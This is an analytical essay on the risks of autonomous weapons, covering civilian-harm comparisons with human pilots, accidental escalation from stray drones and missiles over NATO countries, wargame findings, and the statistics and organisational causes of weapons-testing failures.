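Autonomous weapons could also spare civilians. Kramer cites some experts who would even require AI in future weapons, because recognition software can check what is below before a weapon strikes, which unguided bombs and ordinary shells cannot do. A missile that could recognise a school playground might have aborted over Minab. That protection would be weakest in fog or dust, when the software may fail to detect children.

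People also make mistakes, and unlike software, they can panic, tire or take revenge. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado believed it was under attack. Tired soldiers miss things, and fog hides a pedestrian from a pilot as well as from software. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after US forces misidentified the target.

The Austrian colonel Markus Reisner argues the opposite in *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*, saying that even a distant human pilot can hesitate or change course at the last moment, whereas an algorithm reacts to the pattern it was trained on, no matter who is standing beside the target. Many Ukrainian manufacturers also keep a person in charge of the strike. Ihor Matviyuk of Aero Center told Air Force Times that the operator always commands the final impact so that civilians do not come under fire, although his company wants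 to automate more of the operator's other work.

Reisner's argument holds only for pilots who want to spare civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Hunted From Above* (2025) documents Russian drone attacks on civilians in Kherson. In one, a drone followed a 23-year-old woman on a bicycle for nearly 300 metres and dropped a munition that wounded her. The attack was deliberate, and counting it as an error of perception would make software look safer than people for the wrong reason. A commander who wants to attack civilians can also give an autonomous drone a target profile that fits them. A fair comparison of mistakes has to exclude deliberate attacks, whether a pilot or software controls the drone, and count them separately.

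A fair comparison would have pilots, last-mile autonomy and autonomous weapons attack the same kinds of target under the same orders, in the same weather and terrain, with the same number of bystanders. Some of the pilots should be at the end of a long shift. Researchers could assign the missions at random on a range with dummy warheads and mannequins, and count the bystanders hit for every real target destroyed.

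Results for each kind of weather matter more than the average. In this hypothetical example, the software is better in clear air and worse in fog.

| Attacks on the wrong object | Pilot | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 2% | 1% |
| Fog | 6% | 10% |
| Average with 10% of attacks in fog | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| Average with 40% of attacks in fog | 3.6% | 4.6% |

The software would do better in a trial held in a dry summer and the pilots would do better in a wet autumn, even if neither had changed. An army with these results should use the software only in clear air. By the usual statistical standards (5 percent significance and 80 percent power), it would take about 2,300 attacks by each to distinguish 2 percent from 1 percent in clear air, and about 700 by each to distinguish 6 percent from 10 percent in fog.

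A lower error rate per attack would not guarantee fewer deaths. If autonomy halved the rate of mistakes but made attacks so cheap that an army launched four times as many, the number of mistakes would double. Yildirim quotes a similar concern from Amnesty International and the digital rights group Access Now, who object to the speed and scale of AI-generated targeting as well as its errors.

Fog grounds many piloted drones, so the alternative to an autonomous strike in fog may be artillery or no attack at all. A trial of autonomous drones therefore needs to include the missions a pilot would have called off. The drones may save civilians if they replace unguided shells on those missions, but if nobody would otherwise have attacked that day, any bystanders they hit are additional casualties.

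## How an accident could widen a conflict

An accident with a weapon can do far more harm if a government mistakes it for an attack. Accidental escalation is a rise in conflict that follows from an act no government intended. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, distinguish it from inadvertent escalation, in which a government acts on purpose without realising it is crossing a line its opponent cares about.

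One crisis can include both an accident and a deliberate but misjudged attack. Suppose a drone accidentally drifts across a border and destroys a radar station. The other side bombs the drone's launch site and expects the matter to end there, but the first side takes the bombing for the start of a war.

### From a stray weapon to a wider war

An accident has to pass through four links before it widens a conflict.

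1. A weapon does something its users did not intend, such as crossing a border after a navigation error. Armies can make this rarer by choosing safer routes. Estonia has told Ukraine to keep its drones as far from NATO territory as possible, according to WOKV's *Romanian jet shoots down what’s believed to have been a Ukrainian drone*.
2. The other side has to work out what happened, often from a radar track and some wreckage. A quick admission helps, as do shared tracking data and access to the debris.
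3. Leaders feel pressure to answer before they know the cause, because they fear a second blow or want to look strong. They can wait longer if their forces would survive that blow, or if their rules require them to identify the object or consult allies first.
4. They respond, and the first side has to interpret the response. It is less likely to mistake the shooting down of an intruder for an attack than a raid across the border.

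Suppose an accident widens a conflict only if a government mistakes it for an attack and responds with force, and another government then misreads the response. If the probabilities of these three steps are 10, 20 and 10 percent, which are invented figures, the chance of escalation per accident is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.002, or one in 500. With 100 accidents a year, the chance of at least one escalation that year would be about 18 percent. Whatever the real probabilities are, halving any one of them halves the risk per accident.

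### The Soviet missile alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system Oko reported, with its highest level of confidence, that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was responsible for alerting the leadership. According to Horowitz and colleagues, he put the odds of a real attack at 50/50, had "a funny feeling" in his gut and reported a malfunction.

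The usual explanation is that the satellites' sensors registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flare of rocket engines. If so, no jamming or hostile act was involved. The alarm was a false positive with a high confidence score, similar to software misclassifying a snow-covered tractor as a tank. Oko was a warning system, not an autonomous weapon, and could not launch anything. If Petrov had passed on the alarm, Soviet leaders would still have had to decide how to respond.

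Petrov broke the second link, the interpretation of the event. The display made this harder by presenting an interpretation as a fact. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a warning system should report what it measured, in this case a "flash", although its operators must then take the extra step of interpreting it.

The alarm also came at a time when Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack. They used a computer program, VRYAN, to track the balance of forces. Intelligence officers tended to supply data that fitted their leaders' fears, so the program's output reinforced those fears. A false alarm is more dangerous when leaders already expect an attack.

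### Three accidents in 2022

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which is not an autonomous weapon, and it landed about 120 kilometres inside Pakistan. It carried no warhead and hurt nobody. India said nothing publicly for two days, then blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. But the main cause was human error. An air force inquiry later found that officers had not followed standard procedure, and the government dismissed three of them. Pakistan protested and demanded a joint investigation but did not fire back.

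The next night, a Soviet-built Tu-141 reconnaissance drone crashed near a student dormitory in Zagreb, Croatia, without hurting anyone. It had come from the direction of Ukraine and crossed Romania and Hungary. Russia and Ukraine both denied launching it. A Tu-141 follows a programmed route and does not look for targets. A navigation failure would explain the crash, but nobody has publicly proved that one occurred or shown whether weather played a part.

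In the third accident, on 15 November, an S-300 air defence missile hit the Polish village of Przewodów and killed two farm workers. The Blaze's *Ukrainian military drone shot down over NATO country, prompting apologies* (2026) reports that Ukrainian officials and several news organisations first suggested that Russia was responsible. By the next day, Polish and NATO leaders thought that Ukraine had probably fired the missile at incoming Russian ones. Ukraine's president disputed this. If the Polish account is right, a defensive missile missed its target and landed in Poland. There is no sign that weather caused the accident, and soldiers choose an S-300's targets.

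Hindustan Times' *Russian missiles land in Poland, as Europe held military drills nearby* explains that Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which an attack on one member counts as an attack on all, is never automatic, because all members have to agree to invoke it. This gives them time to find out who fired. Article 4 provides only for emergency consultations. The Blaze, a conservative US outlet, therefore overstates the danger when it writes that a Russian strike would have been enough to trigger Article 5.

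### Drones and missiles over NATO countries

Since 2025, such incidents have become routine. Romania alone recorded more than 40 drone incursions in the first half of 2026, according to The Kyiv Independent's *As Russian drone incursions escalate, NATO weighs costs of shooting back*. The table lists the main cases.

| Incident | Best-supported cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025: about 20 Russian drones enter Poland | Disputed, with early signs of intent | Allied jets shoot down four, and Poland invokes Article 4 |
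| March 2026: two Ukrainian drones stray into Estonia and Latvia, and one hits an Estonian power station | Probably Russian jamming | No military response reported |
| May 2026: two drones, probably Ukrainian, crash in Latvia, and one damages four oil tanks | Probably Russian jamming | Latvia's government falls over its handling of stray drones |
| 19 May 2026: a Ukrainian drone enters Estonia | Russian jamming, according to Estonia | A Romanian jet shoots it down, and Ukraine apologises |
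| 29 May 2026: a Russian drone hits a residential building in Galați, Romania, and injures two people | Not established | Romania hardens its stance and shoots down four drones from July |
| 20 November 2026: three Russian cruise missiles fall in Poland | Disputed | NATO sends a surveillance plane and holds emergency talks |

None of the accounts attributes an incursion to weather or reports that a weapon chose its own target. They therefore show how governments react to weapons that cross a border, but not how autonomous weapons behave in fog. Western officials suspect that Russia intended some of the incursions, while other drones went off course by mistake or after Ukrainian defences hit them.

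NATO did not treat the September 2025 incursion of Russian drones into Poland as an attack, although its preliminary assessment found signs of intent, according to the Latvian news site Press in *НАТО не считает вторжение дронов РФ в Польшу нападением*. A government can suspect that an incursion was intentional and still limit its response.

In the Estonian case, quick communication broke the second link. Latvia warned Estonia that the drone was coming, and Ukraine's defence minister apologised by telephone the same day (Pala and Bir, 2026, *NATO confirms Romanian fighter jet shot down drone over Estonian airspace*). But WOKV reports that Russia's foreign intelligence service claimed that day that Ukraine was preparing to launch drones from the Baltic countries, and threatened Latvia with "just retribution". Latvia's president called the claim a lie. Stray drones in the region can make such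 a claim sound more plausible, even though Russian jamming sent them there.

### The missiles of 20 November 2026

In the most serious recent case, Poland first reported two missiles and a suspected drone on its territory during a large Russian attack on Ukraine. Investigators later found that all three objects were Kh-101 cruise missiles, according to Defence24's *East Front News #122*. They injured nobody. The Kh-101 is not an autonomous weapon, because people program its target.

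Polish Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the incident looked like an intentional provocation. European troops were exercising nearby for a possible postwar mission in Ukraine, and one missile came down about 35 kilometres from them. The timing is weak evidence of intent because the exercise lasted two weeks, so a large attack on Ukraine could easily have coincided with it. Hours earlier, President Vladimir Putin had vowed to retaliate for Ukrainian strikes on the Crimean bridge, which explains the date of the bombardment regardless of the exercise.

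The number of missiles does not prove intent either. *Russian missiles that fell in Poland were only weeks old* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Russia fired an estimated 72 Kh-101s that night. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of straying into Poland, three or more would do so on only about 4 percent of such nights. But the missiles may have shared route data, and the same jamming or storm may have affected them. A single fault could therefore have sent three astray together, which can look just like a planned salvo.

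Governments also disagreed about Russia's intentions. The day before the missiles fell, US President Donald Trump told Fox News that Putin had previously sent drones and some small missiles into Poland by mistake. The Armenian news site Mitk quotes Tusk as replying that nobody would now pretend this was an innocent accident. Britain's defence intelligence chief, speaking later that day, was confident that Russia was not actively seeking war with NATO. Even if that is right, Russia could have meant to frighten Poland.

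Bad weather affected the response. The Kyiv Independent's *Swedish Gripen pilot unable to shoot down suspected Russian missile over Poland* reports that a Swedish fighter pilot had permission to shoot down one of the missiles but held fire after failing to identify it by eye or with the aircraft's cameras. NATO's peacetime rules require pilots to identify a target before firing so that they do not hit a civilian aircraft, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno.

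A country can also hold fire for practical reasons. In UA.News' *Poland explained why it isn't shooting down all Russian missiles*, Poland's prosecutor general says that when a missile is heading for a forest or field, debris from an interception may endanger more people than the crash would. Later in November, a commander authorised Polish forces to shoot down a Russian drone, but they did not fire because it turned back and shooting might have endangered civilians.

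Poland wants NATO to consider destroying Russian missiles before they reach the alliance, possibly over Ukraine. This could prevent deaths in Poland, but Moscow could more easily see interceptions over Ukraine as NATO joining the war. On 2 December, NATO Secretary-General Mark Rutte said there was "no consensus" for such interceptions, according to Associated Press' *Poland urges NATO to consider destroying Russian missiles and drones* (2026). US Secretary of State Marco Rubio warned of signs that the war could spread, according to The Korea Times' *Poland urges NATO to consider destroying Russian missiles, drones before they land* (2026). He seemed to be referring partly to a Ukrainian drone attack on a Russian warship in Libya, so accidents are only part of this danger.

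A deliberate attack could also be mistaken for an accident. Tusk has warned that Moscow could attack NATO territory and portray the attack as an accident, according to London Business News' *Russian drones trigger alerts across NATO airspace scrambling fighter jets*. Each real accident makes that excuse more believable. Forgiving every incursion may therefore invite such attacks, but a government that treats them all as deliberate may start a war over a navigation fault.

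### The flash-war argument

Petrov and the pilots over Estonia and Poland had only minutes to decide what to do, while governments usually had hours or days. Paul Scharre worries about a war that moves too fast for people to decide at all. His argument in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018) starts with the stock market. Trading programs react to prices, and to each other, within microseconds. Sometimes one program's sales push down the price, which makes other programs sell, and the market collapses within minutes. In the best-known of these "flash crashes", on 6 May 2010, US share prices fell about 9 percent during the day and recovered most of the loss within the hour.

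Armed forces could create a similar loop. Suppose two countries patrol a border with armed drones that return fire automatically. Low sun glints off one country's drone, and the other country's drone misclassifies the glint as a muzzle flash and fires. The first country's drones shoot back. If each response takes two seconds and a supervisor needs a minute to understand what is happening, the drones will return fire 30 times before anyone can order a stop. If a person had to approve every shot, the two sides might resolve the mistake by telephone instead.

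Many weapons with the same software can fail together. Scharre lists unintended escalation among the possible results of a failure. If twenty drones misread the same patch of glare and fire within seconds, the other side will probably see a coordinated attack, and will struggle to believe assurances that the cause was a software error.

Stock exchanges limit flash crashes with circuit breakers, which stop trading in a share when its price moves too quickly. This works because one operator controls the market and can halt every trader at once. In war, no one has that control over both sides, so each would have to trust the other to stop. After the 2010 crash, exchanges also cancelled many trades made at absurd prices, but an attack that sinks a ship can't be reversed.

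In other ways, war is less prone to such a spiral than financial trading. Trading programs can place a million orders without moving anything, but a drone has to be within range of its target and soon runs out of ammunition. Ten drones with one missile each can fire only ten missiles before people have to send more drones. A flash war would therefore tend to end quickly unless the automated forces were large or a human decided to continue. Even so, the first few minutes might kill hundreds of people and give both governments a reason to keep fighting.

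Horowitz and colleagues describe a worse possibility, in which an autonomous weapon hits a command system that controls both conventional and nuclear forces. The victim might fear that it was about to lose the ability to strike back. This could pressure its leaders to use nuclear weapons early, even though the weapon that hit the system was conventional.

### What wargames have found

No flash war has happened yet, so part of the evidence comes from games. In RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues used a wargame to explore how autonomous systems might affect a conventional conflict. The players had crewed and uncrewed forces, and they set their machines to different levels of autonomy to signal how determined they were. In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. The signaling may also be dangerous, because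 a side that gives its machines more autonomy to look resolute loses some of its chances to stop them.

The game also suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis. For example, if a navy turned its ships around to show restraint, a machine might not recognize the signal.

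These findings are useful as warnings but are little help in estimating how likely escalation is. RAND calls the work exploratory and recommends games with further scenarios. A game without a comparison group cannot show that speed caused the escalation, because the same players might also have escalated with slower weapons. People also take risks in a game that they might avoid if real sailors could die. A better test would run the same crisis many times, with teams randomly assigned fast or slow systems.

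*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) came closer to such a test. In the study, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advised a US president during a fictional crisis near Taiwan, where a US carrier group faced many small vessels of China's maritime militia. In the first move, the teams set rules for using a new AI weapon, whose accuracy and crew training varied at random between teams. In the second, they learned that the president had used the weapon regardless of their advice, and that it had misfired and killed Chinese militia members. The teams then planned their response to a China that sought either to escalate or to keep the status quo.

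China's posture affected the teams' choices, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect on the rules they set. This fits the idea that leaders pay more attention to an opponent's apparent intentions than to technical details. However, with about 24 teams on each side of a comparison, the study could reliably detect only a large difference, such as 30 percent of teams versus 70 percent. The game also didn't test the harder question of whether real Chinese leaders would believe the American explanation, because the players were on the American side and knew that the weapon had malfunctioned, and the game's designers scripted China's reaction.

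Another game, by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution, dealt with prevention. According to Breaking Defense, its conclusion was that Washington should lead in creating rules to keep American and Chinese uncrewed vehicles from colliding. Such rules would aim to prevent the accident that starts the escalation, but they depend on a robot boat still being able to detect the other vessel in rough seas.

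### Why past accidents have not caused wars

Horowitz and colleagues know of no accidental war, and write that accidents have often raised tension between countries without leading to escalation. This pattern held from 2022 to 2026, when two deaths in Przewodów, a missile deep inside Pakistan and dozens of incursions into Romania led to protests, consultations and stronger defences, but not to war. Governments that don't want a war have good reason to accept an innocent explanation, or at least to wait for one.

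Past incidents cannot prove that the risk of war is tiny. By the 3/n rule, even 300 similar incidents without a war would be compatible with a risk of up to 1 percent each. At that rate, another 100 incidents would have a 63 percent chance of causing at least one war. These figures are upper limits, and knowledge of how governments behave suggests the risk is much lower. But most of the incidents did little damage, so they are weaker evidence of what would happen if a stray missile hit a full school or a nuclear command post.

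Removing the crew may also make escalation less likely. When Iran shot down a large US reconnaissance drone in June 2019, Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. When Turkey shot down a Russian bomber in 2015 and its pilot died, Russia imposed economic sanctions. Both shootings were deliberate, and two cases involving different governments are weak evidence. But leaders plausibly feel less pressure to retaliate for the loss of a machine, and NATO has shot down Russian and Ukrainian drones without a military response.

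The advantage of having no crew applies only to the loss of the aircraft itself. An uncrewed aircraft can still kill people on the ground. Romania's firmer response followed injuries in an apartment building, not the loss of an aircraft. If governments worry less about losing drones, they may also send more of them close to a rival's border and shoot more readily at the rival's drones. Incidents would then be more frequent, though each would be less dangerous.

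### Would faster automated responses change the record?

The reassuring record comes from accidents in which people interpreted what had happened and chose the response. In several cases, they used the delay well. Poland and its allies took about a day to reassess the missile that landed in Przewodów, and India did not admit its launch for two days. An automated response within seconds would have come before any of this information was available.

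In the earlier example, governments misread 10 percent of accidents and answered 20 percent of those with force, and the other side had a 10 percent chance of misreading the response. Together, these gave a risk of one in 500 per accident. If software retaliated automatically against every intrusion, only the last 10 percent chance would still limit the risk, which would rise to one in ten, or 50 times as high.

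That is an extreme case, and the risk depends largely on what the software is allowed to attack. Shooting down a drone over one's own territory is less provocative than striking the drone's launch site. It may even reduce the danger by preventing a hit on an apartment building that could lead to retaliation. The main risk of automatic interception is hitting the wrong aircraft, as the Patriot batteries did in 2003 even though people approved the shots. On 20 November, a system that fired on radar data alone might have destroyed the missile that the Swedish pilot could not identify, but on another cloudy night the unidentified object might be an airliner.

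Automation can also give leaders more time. Horowitz and colleagues point out that software can sort through masses of sensor data and might reassure a government that no surprise attack is under way. An automated response also does not have to be fast. According to former Soviet officers, once the semi-automated Soviet retaliation system Perimeter had detected a nuclear explosion and lost contact with the general staff, it was to wait between about 15 minutes and an hour for an order to halt. Such a delay leaves time to correct a false alarm, but it would be useless against a drone seconds from its target.

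Governments that fear a disarming first strike have the most reason to give up that delay. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the effect of AI on nuclear stability depends fundamentally on whether countries could still strike back after an attack. A country that is confident it could strike back can treat an unclear signal as a possible cloud or broken sensor. A less confident country may set its warning software to miss as few attacks as possible, which produces more false alarms, and leave its leaders less time to check them.

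## Why testing misses failures

Armies test weapons partly to prevent accidents that could kill civilians or alarm a neighbouring country. A test can show that a weapon works under the test's conditions, but it takes far more trials to show that the weapon rarely fails in all the weather and terrain it may encounter in a war.

### How many trials it takes

The 3/n rule follows from a short calculation. Suppose a weapon attacks the wrong object with probability p on each mission. The chance that n independent trials all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below p, testers need enough flawless trials to bring this chance down to 5 percent:

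(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For a rate of 1 in 1,000, n is about 3,000. If one trial goes wrong, the requirement rises to about 4,700.

These trials cover only the conditions in which they take place. Five kinds of weather, four kinds of terrain, four seasons and three levels of light make 240 combinations. Testing each one 3,000 times would take 720,000 trials, or almost 20 years at 100 trials a day. Some combinations, such as a snowstorm in summer, hardly ever occur, but the list also leaves out temperature, and adding three levels of it would triple the total. Developers may also have to repeat trials whenever they update the software, and Ukrainian drone makers update theirs continually.

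*Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a study for the US Navy, recommends that tests represent the expected operating environment "to the greatest extent practicable". The recommendation sets no minimum, and what is practicable depends on money and staff.

Real trials can be very small. The HX-2, an AI-assisted attack drone from the German company Helsing, scored 17 hits in 17 launches in a German trial in October 2025, according to UNITED24 Media. Army Recognition's *U.S. Soldiers Test Helsing HX-2 AI Strike Drone Achieving 15 Kills* (2026) reports that US soldiers achieved 15 kills in 17 engagements with it in an exercise in Lithuania. At the front in Ukraine, it hit its target in only 5 of 14 cases, according to a Ukrainian document described in Militarnyi's *WELT*.

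Seventeen hits in 17 launches are compatible with a true miss rate of up to 16 percent. Even at that rate, the chance of five or fewer hits in 14 is less than 1 in 10,000. Bad luck alone can't explain the difference unless the 14 cases were an unusually poor selection. Militarnyi lists unstable video, limited target acquisition and rigid touch controls as causes, and does not mention weather. One HX-2 crew that DW visited had considered wind, rain and cloud and picked a clear day. If other crews do the same, even hundreds of combat flights will provide little evidence about performance in bad weather. Helsing told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment.

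### Simulation, hard cases and pooling

Testers can run fewer real trials by simulating some, concentrating on the hardest conditions, or pooling similar ones, but each method depends on an assumption that may be wrong.

A computer can simulate 720,000 missions far faster than an army can fly them, but the results are only reliable if the simulator reproduces whatever makes the real weapon fail. Suppose the weapon fails in 0.5 percent of real missions, and the simulator models the causes of four fifths of these failures. Developers find and fix those causes, and the next million simulated missions go perfectly. The weapon still fails in one of every 1,000 real missions, perhaps because the simulator includes rain on the lens but not ice. Testers can check a simulator against real trials, but they usually have the least real data for the rarest weather.

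Testing only the worst condition could reduce the 240 sets of trials to one, because a weapon that passes 3,000 trials in that condition should be at least as safe in the others. But testers must know which condition is worst, and this differs between parts of the weapon. A thermal camera may do worst on a clear morning, when a truck and the ground are equally warm, while terrain matching may fail over fresh snow in sunshine.

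The conditions that make targets hardest to find may also be fairly safe for bystanders. A drone whose camera detects nothing in dense fog will make no wrong attacks there, so it could pass a test in fog that counts only wrong attacks. On a bright day, the same drone might mistake reflections for targets and attack them.

Testers can run extra trials in hard conditions and then weight the results by how often those conditions occur. Suppose storms affect 1 percent of missions, and the weapon fails in 10 percent of missions in storms and 1 in 10,000 otherwise. Its overall failure rate is about 0.11 percent. In 3,000 randomly chosen missions, testers would see only about 30 storms and three failures in them. If they flew 1,500 of the missions in storms, they would see about 150 failures and could estimate the failure rate in storms much more precisely. The weighted result is accurate only if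 testers know how common storms will be. If the army later fights where storms affect 10 percent of missions, the overall failure rate rises to about 1 percent.

Pooling treats similar conditions, such as light rain in spring and in autumn, as one. Sorting the 240 combinations into 12 groups of 20 would reduce the requirement to 36,000 trials. This assumes that the failure rate is about the same throughout a group. If the 3,000 trials for a group are spread evenly, each condition gets 150. Suppose the weapon fails in 1 percent of missions in one condition and never in the other 19. The group's average failure rate is 1 in 2,000, which meets the limit, although one condition exceeds it tenfold. The 150 trials in that condition also have a 22 percent chance of producing no failures.

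### When one cause disables every weapon

All these calculations treat trials as independent, but trials are not independent when failures share a common cause. In that case, the average failure rate does not show how bad the worst day can be.

Suppose an army launches 100 weapons at a time. In one case, each weapon has an independent 5 percent chance of failing. In the other, a fog bank disables all 100 in 5 percent of launches, and none fail in the rest.

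| | Independent failures | One fog bank |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that more than 10 fail | about 1% | 5% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | practically zero | 5% |

If testers flew one weapon at a time on randomly chosen days, they would measure a 5 percent failure rate in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, testers have to fly many weapons together and compare the results from different days.

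Common causes also make a large test less informative than it looks. If testers fly 100 weapons on each of 30 days without a failure, they have 3,000 successful flights but have sampled only 30 days of weather. Conditions that disable the whole group on up to about 10 percent of days could still have escaped them. A standard formula gives the approximate number of independent trials that a test is worth:

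effective trials = n / [1 + (m − 1)·ρ]

Here n is the total number of trials, m is the number per day, and ρ is the correlation between failures on the same day, which ranges from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if all weapons fail or succeed together. The 3,000 flights provide as much evidence as 30 independent flights if ρ = 1, and as much as about 275 if ρ = 0.1.

Fog can cause several failures at once, and so can shared software. That is why Waymo recalled every robotaxi with the same software after a single flood accident. Scharre points out that thousands of people, by contrast, are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. He also describes how a single event can defeat several safeguards. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, an earthquake cut off the grid power, and the resulting tsunami then rose above the flood wall and disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators.

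An army could mix weapons with different sensors and software, so that fog disables 50 out of 100 weapons instead of all of them. But testers would then have two designs to test, each with its own weaknesses.

### Recent trials in cold, heat and rough ground

Field trials are better at discovering problems than at measuring rare failures. In early 2025, a brigade of the US Army's 10th Mountain Division tested 144 new and experimental drones in wintry Germany, according to Breaking Defense's *Frozen drones and robotic mules* (2025). A small quadcopter that had flown for up to 20 minutes in warmer tests flew for only four or five minutes. Freezing fog sometimes iced the propellers of a larger drone, the Ghost X, and grounded it. The cold hardly affected the battery life of medium- and long-range drones.

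Defense One's *Chilling effects* (2025) reports that the brigade's commander, Colonel Joshua Glonek, also said that freezing temperatures would halve flight times and that some drones crashed. The two accounts probably describe different drones. The difference matters because planning software that halved flight times in the cold would allow the small quadcopter ten minutes, about twice as long as it could fly.

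Batteries were also a main concern during a NATO exercise in Arctic Norway in March 2026, according to Military Times' *After Ukraine, FPV drones could take on Arctic warfare* (2026).

Heat caused different problems in California's Mojave Desert in July 2026. DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026) reports that Anduril's Bolt-M attack drone could overheat if it hovered too long while searching for targets. An autonomous drone circling while it waits for a target could have the same problem. Wind and high ridges limited how far another drone could fly. One soldier had flown the Bolt-M less than half its advertised range of more than 12 miles, but soldiers also flew shorter distances because they shared the airspace with other aircraft.

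The Army kept the manufacturers' staff out of the training area to see how soldiers would manage without them. This made the trial more realistic but the failures harder to diagnose, because the soldiers were still learning to use the drones and the manufacturers could not immediately tell operator error from a malfunction.

The causes of failure were even less clear in a June 2025 trial of long-range attack drones in Alaska. *Jammed and confused* (Albon, 2025) reports that one drone repeatedly failed to find its target and crashed into a hill, and another flew past its target. The testers were jamming the drones at the time, and the official in charge said it was too early to diagnose the failures. The crash is therefore not evidence that the drone could not cope with hills.

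Results for ground robots were mixed. In the German exercise, rough terrain at times forced soldiers with robotic "mules" to leave their planned route, which is a serious drawback for troops trying to stay hidden. In November 2026, soldiers in Hawaii tested supply robots from six companies. Evaluators found that some lacked mobility or were top-heavy, according to MeriTalk's *Army Plans Up to 6 Autonomous Resupply Agreements*. The companies had about 45 days to improve the robots before the next assessment.

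Four vehicles from DARPA's RACER programme did better at Fort Knox, Kentucky, in October. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* reports that they drove off-road and detected simulated targets autonomously, while a person had to approve any shot. The article gives no error count. The US Army also plans to test supply robots in cold weather in Minnesota, according to Peck's *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic* (2026).

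None of these trials measured how often an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong object, and people piloted many of the drones. The Mojave exercise sampled only ten days of desert weather, however many flights it included.

### Three accounts of military accidents

Testing prevents accidents only if somebody acts on the results. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or included it in operators' training before Patriot shot down a British Tornado in 2003. Researchers disagree about why militaries field systems with such faults.

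Sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory holds that accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts interact in ways nobody foresaw. Tight coupling means one failure triggers the next before people can work out what is happening. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a leaky seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. A repair tag kept operators from seeing the light that showed a valve in the emergency cooling system was closed.

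Scharre applies the theory to the Patriot air defense system. In his account of the second fatal shootdown of 2003, a battery falsely detected a missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the battery to "ready", unaware or forgetting that it was set to fire automatically. The battery fired without the operator knowingly approving the shot, and its missile hit a US Navy jet.

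Researchers who study high-reliability organisations are more optimistic. These organisations, such as the crews of US nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers, run hazardous technology with few accidents. They defer to whoever has the most expertise, learn from failures and let experienced operators depart from procedure when safety requires it.

Ding (2024) argues in *Machine Failing* that both theories concentrate on what happens after a military puts a system into service, and so give too little attention to its development. In the waterfall method of software development, a contractor completes requirements, design, programming and testing in sequence. Soldiers try the software near the end, when major changes are expensive. They may then have to work with confusing displays, dangers that only a user would have noticed, or known faults that nobody will pay to fix.

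| Account | Main source of accidents | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents | Unforeseen interactions with no time to respond | Simpler systems, more time between steps, or doing without the system |
| High-reliability organisations | Inexperienced crews and organisations that do not learn | Training, expertise and learning from failures |
| Software development | Developers who hear from users too late | Early and repeated trials with users |

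A failure in the 1991 Gulf War illustrates the third account. The Patriot system's software lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart, and the system failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 US soldiers in Dhahran. Specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long.

Ding examines four cases in detail.

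- In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Its Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. Years earlier, an engineer with combat experience had argued in vain for a display of the rate of climb or descent. Government auditors also found that crews in Aegis tests could deduce the direction, timing and type of the simulated attacks.
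- Patriot fired on the wrong aircraft or locked on to a friendly one in three incidents in 2003, a quarter of its 12 engagements. Poor recognition of friendly aircraft had already appeared in exercises.
- In 2017 the US destroyer John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker, and ten sailors died. Its touch-screen controls had confused the crew about which station was steering. When the Navy later surveyed its crews, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.
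- In 2021 the US Air Force used planning software from its own developers, Kessel Run, to schedule flights out of Kabul. They had built it through repeated trials with users. When demand overloaded it, they made several fixes within 12 hours, with users' help.

The Aegis tests show how even a large number of trials can mislead. A crew that can guess when an attack will come is better prepared than a crew in combat, just as a drone performs better when its operators choose a clear day for the test.

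Ding chose accidents that others had used to illustrate the rival theories, which makes that evidence more persuasive. The comparison with Kabul is weaker because Kessel Run's software scheduled flights and did not identify targets, and its good record comes from a single operation. The study includes no weapon that had a serious accident despite frequent user trials during development, and no waterfall project that stayed safe, so it cannot show how much the development method changes the accident rate.

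The three accounts are also compatible. A poor development process can produce a system too complex for its crew to understand, and better training can only partly make up for that. None of the four cases involved bad weather or modern image recognition, but early trials with users should help with those too. For example, a soldier who has flown drones in freezing fog can warn developers about iced lenses before they choose a camera.

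A report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, found that US testing rules for the programmes that account for most weapons spending largely lack early involvement of testers, repeated testing and continuous feedback from users (MeriTalk, *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*). The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly with five. The Navy rejected the remaining one, on user feedback, saying that its policy already covered it.

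### Fewer testers in the Pentagon

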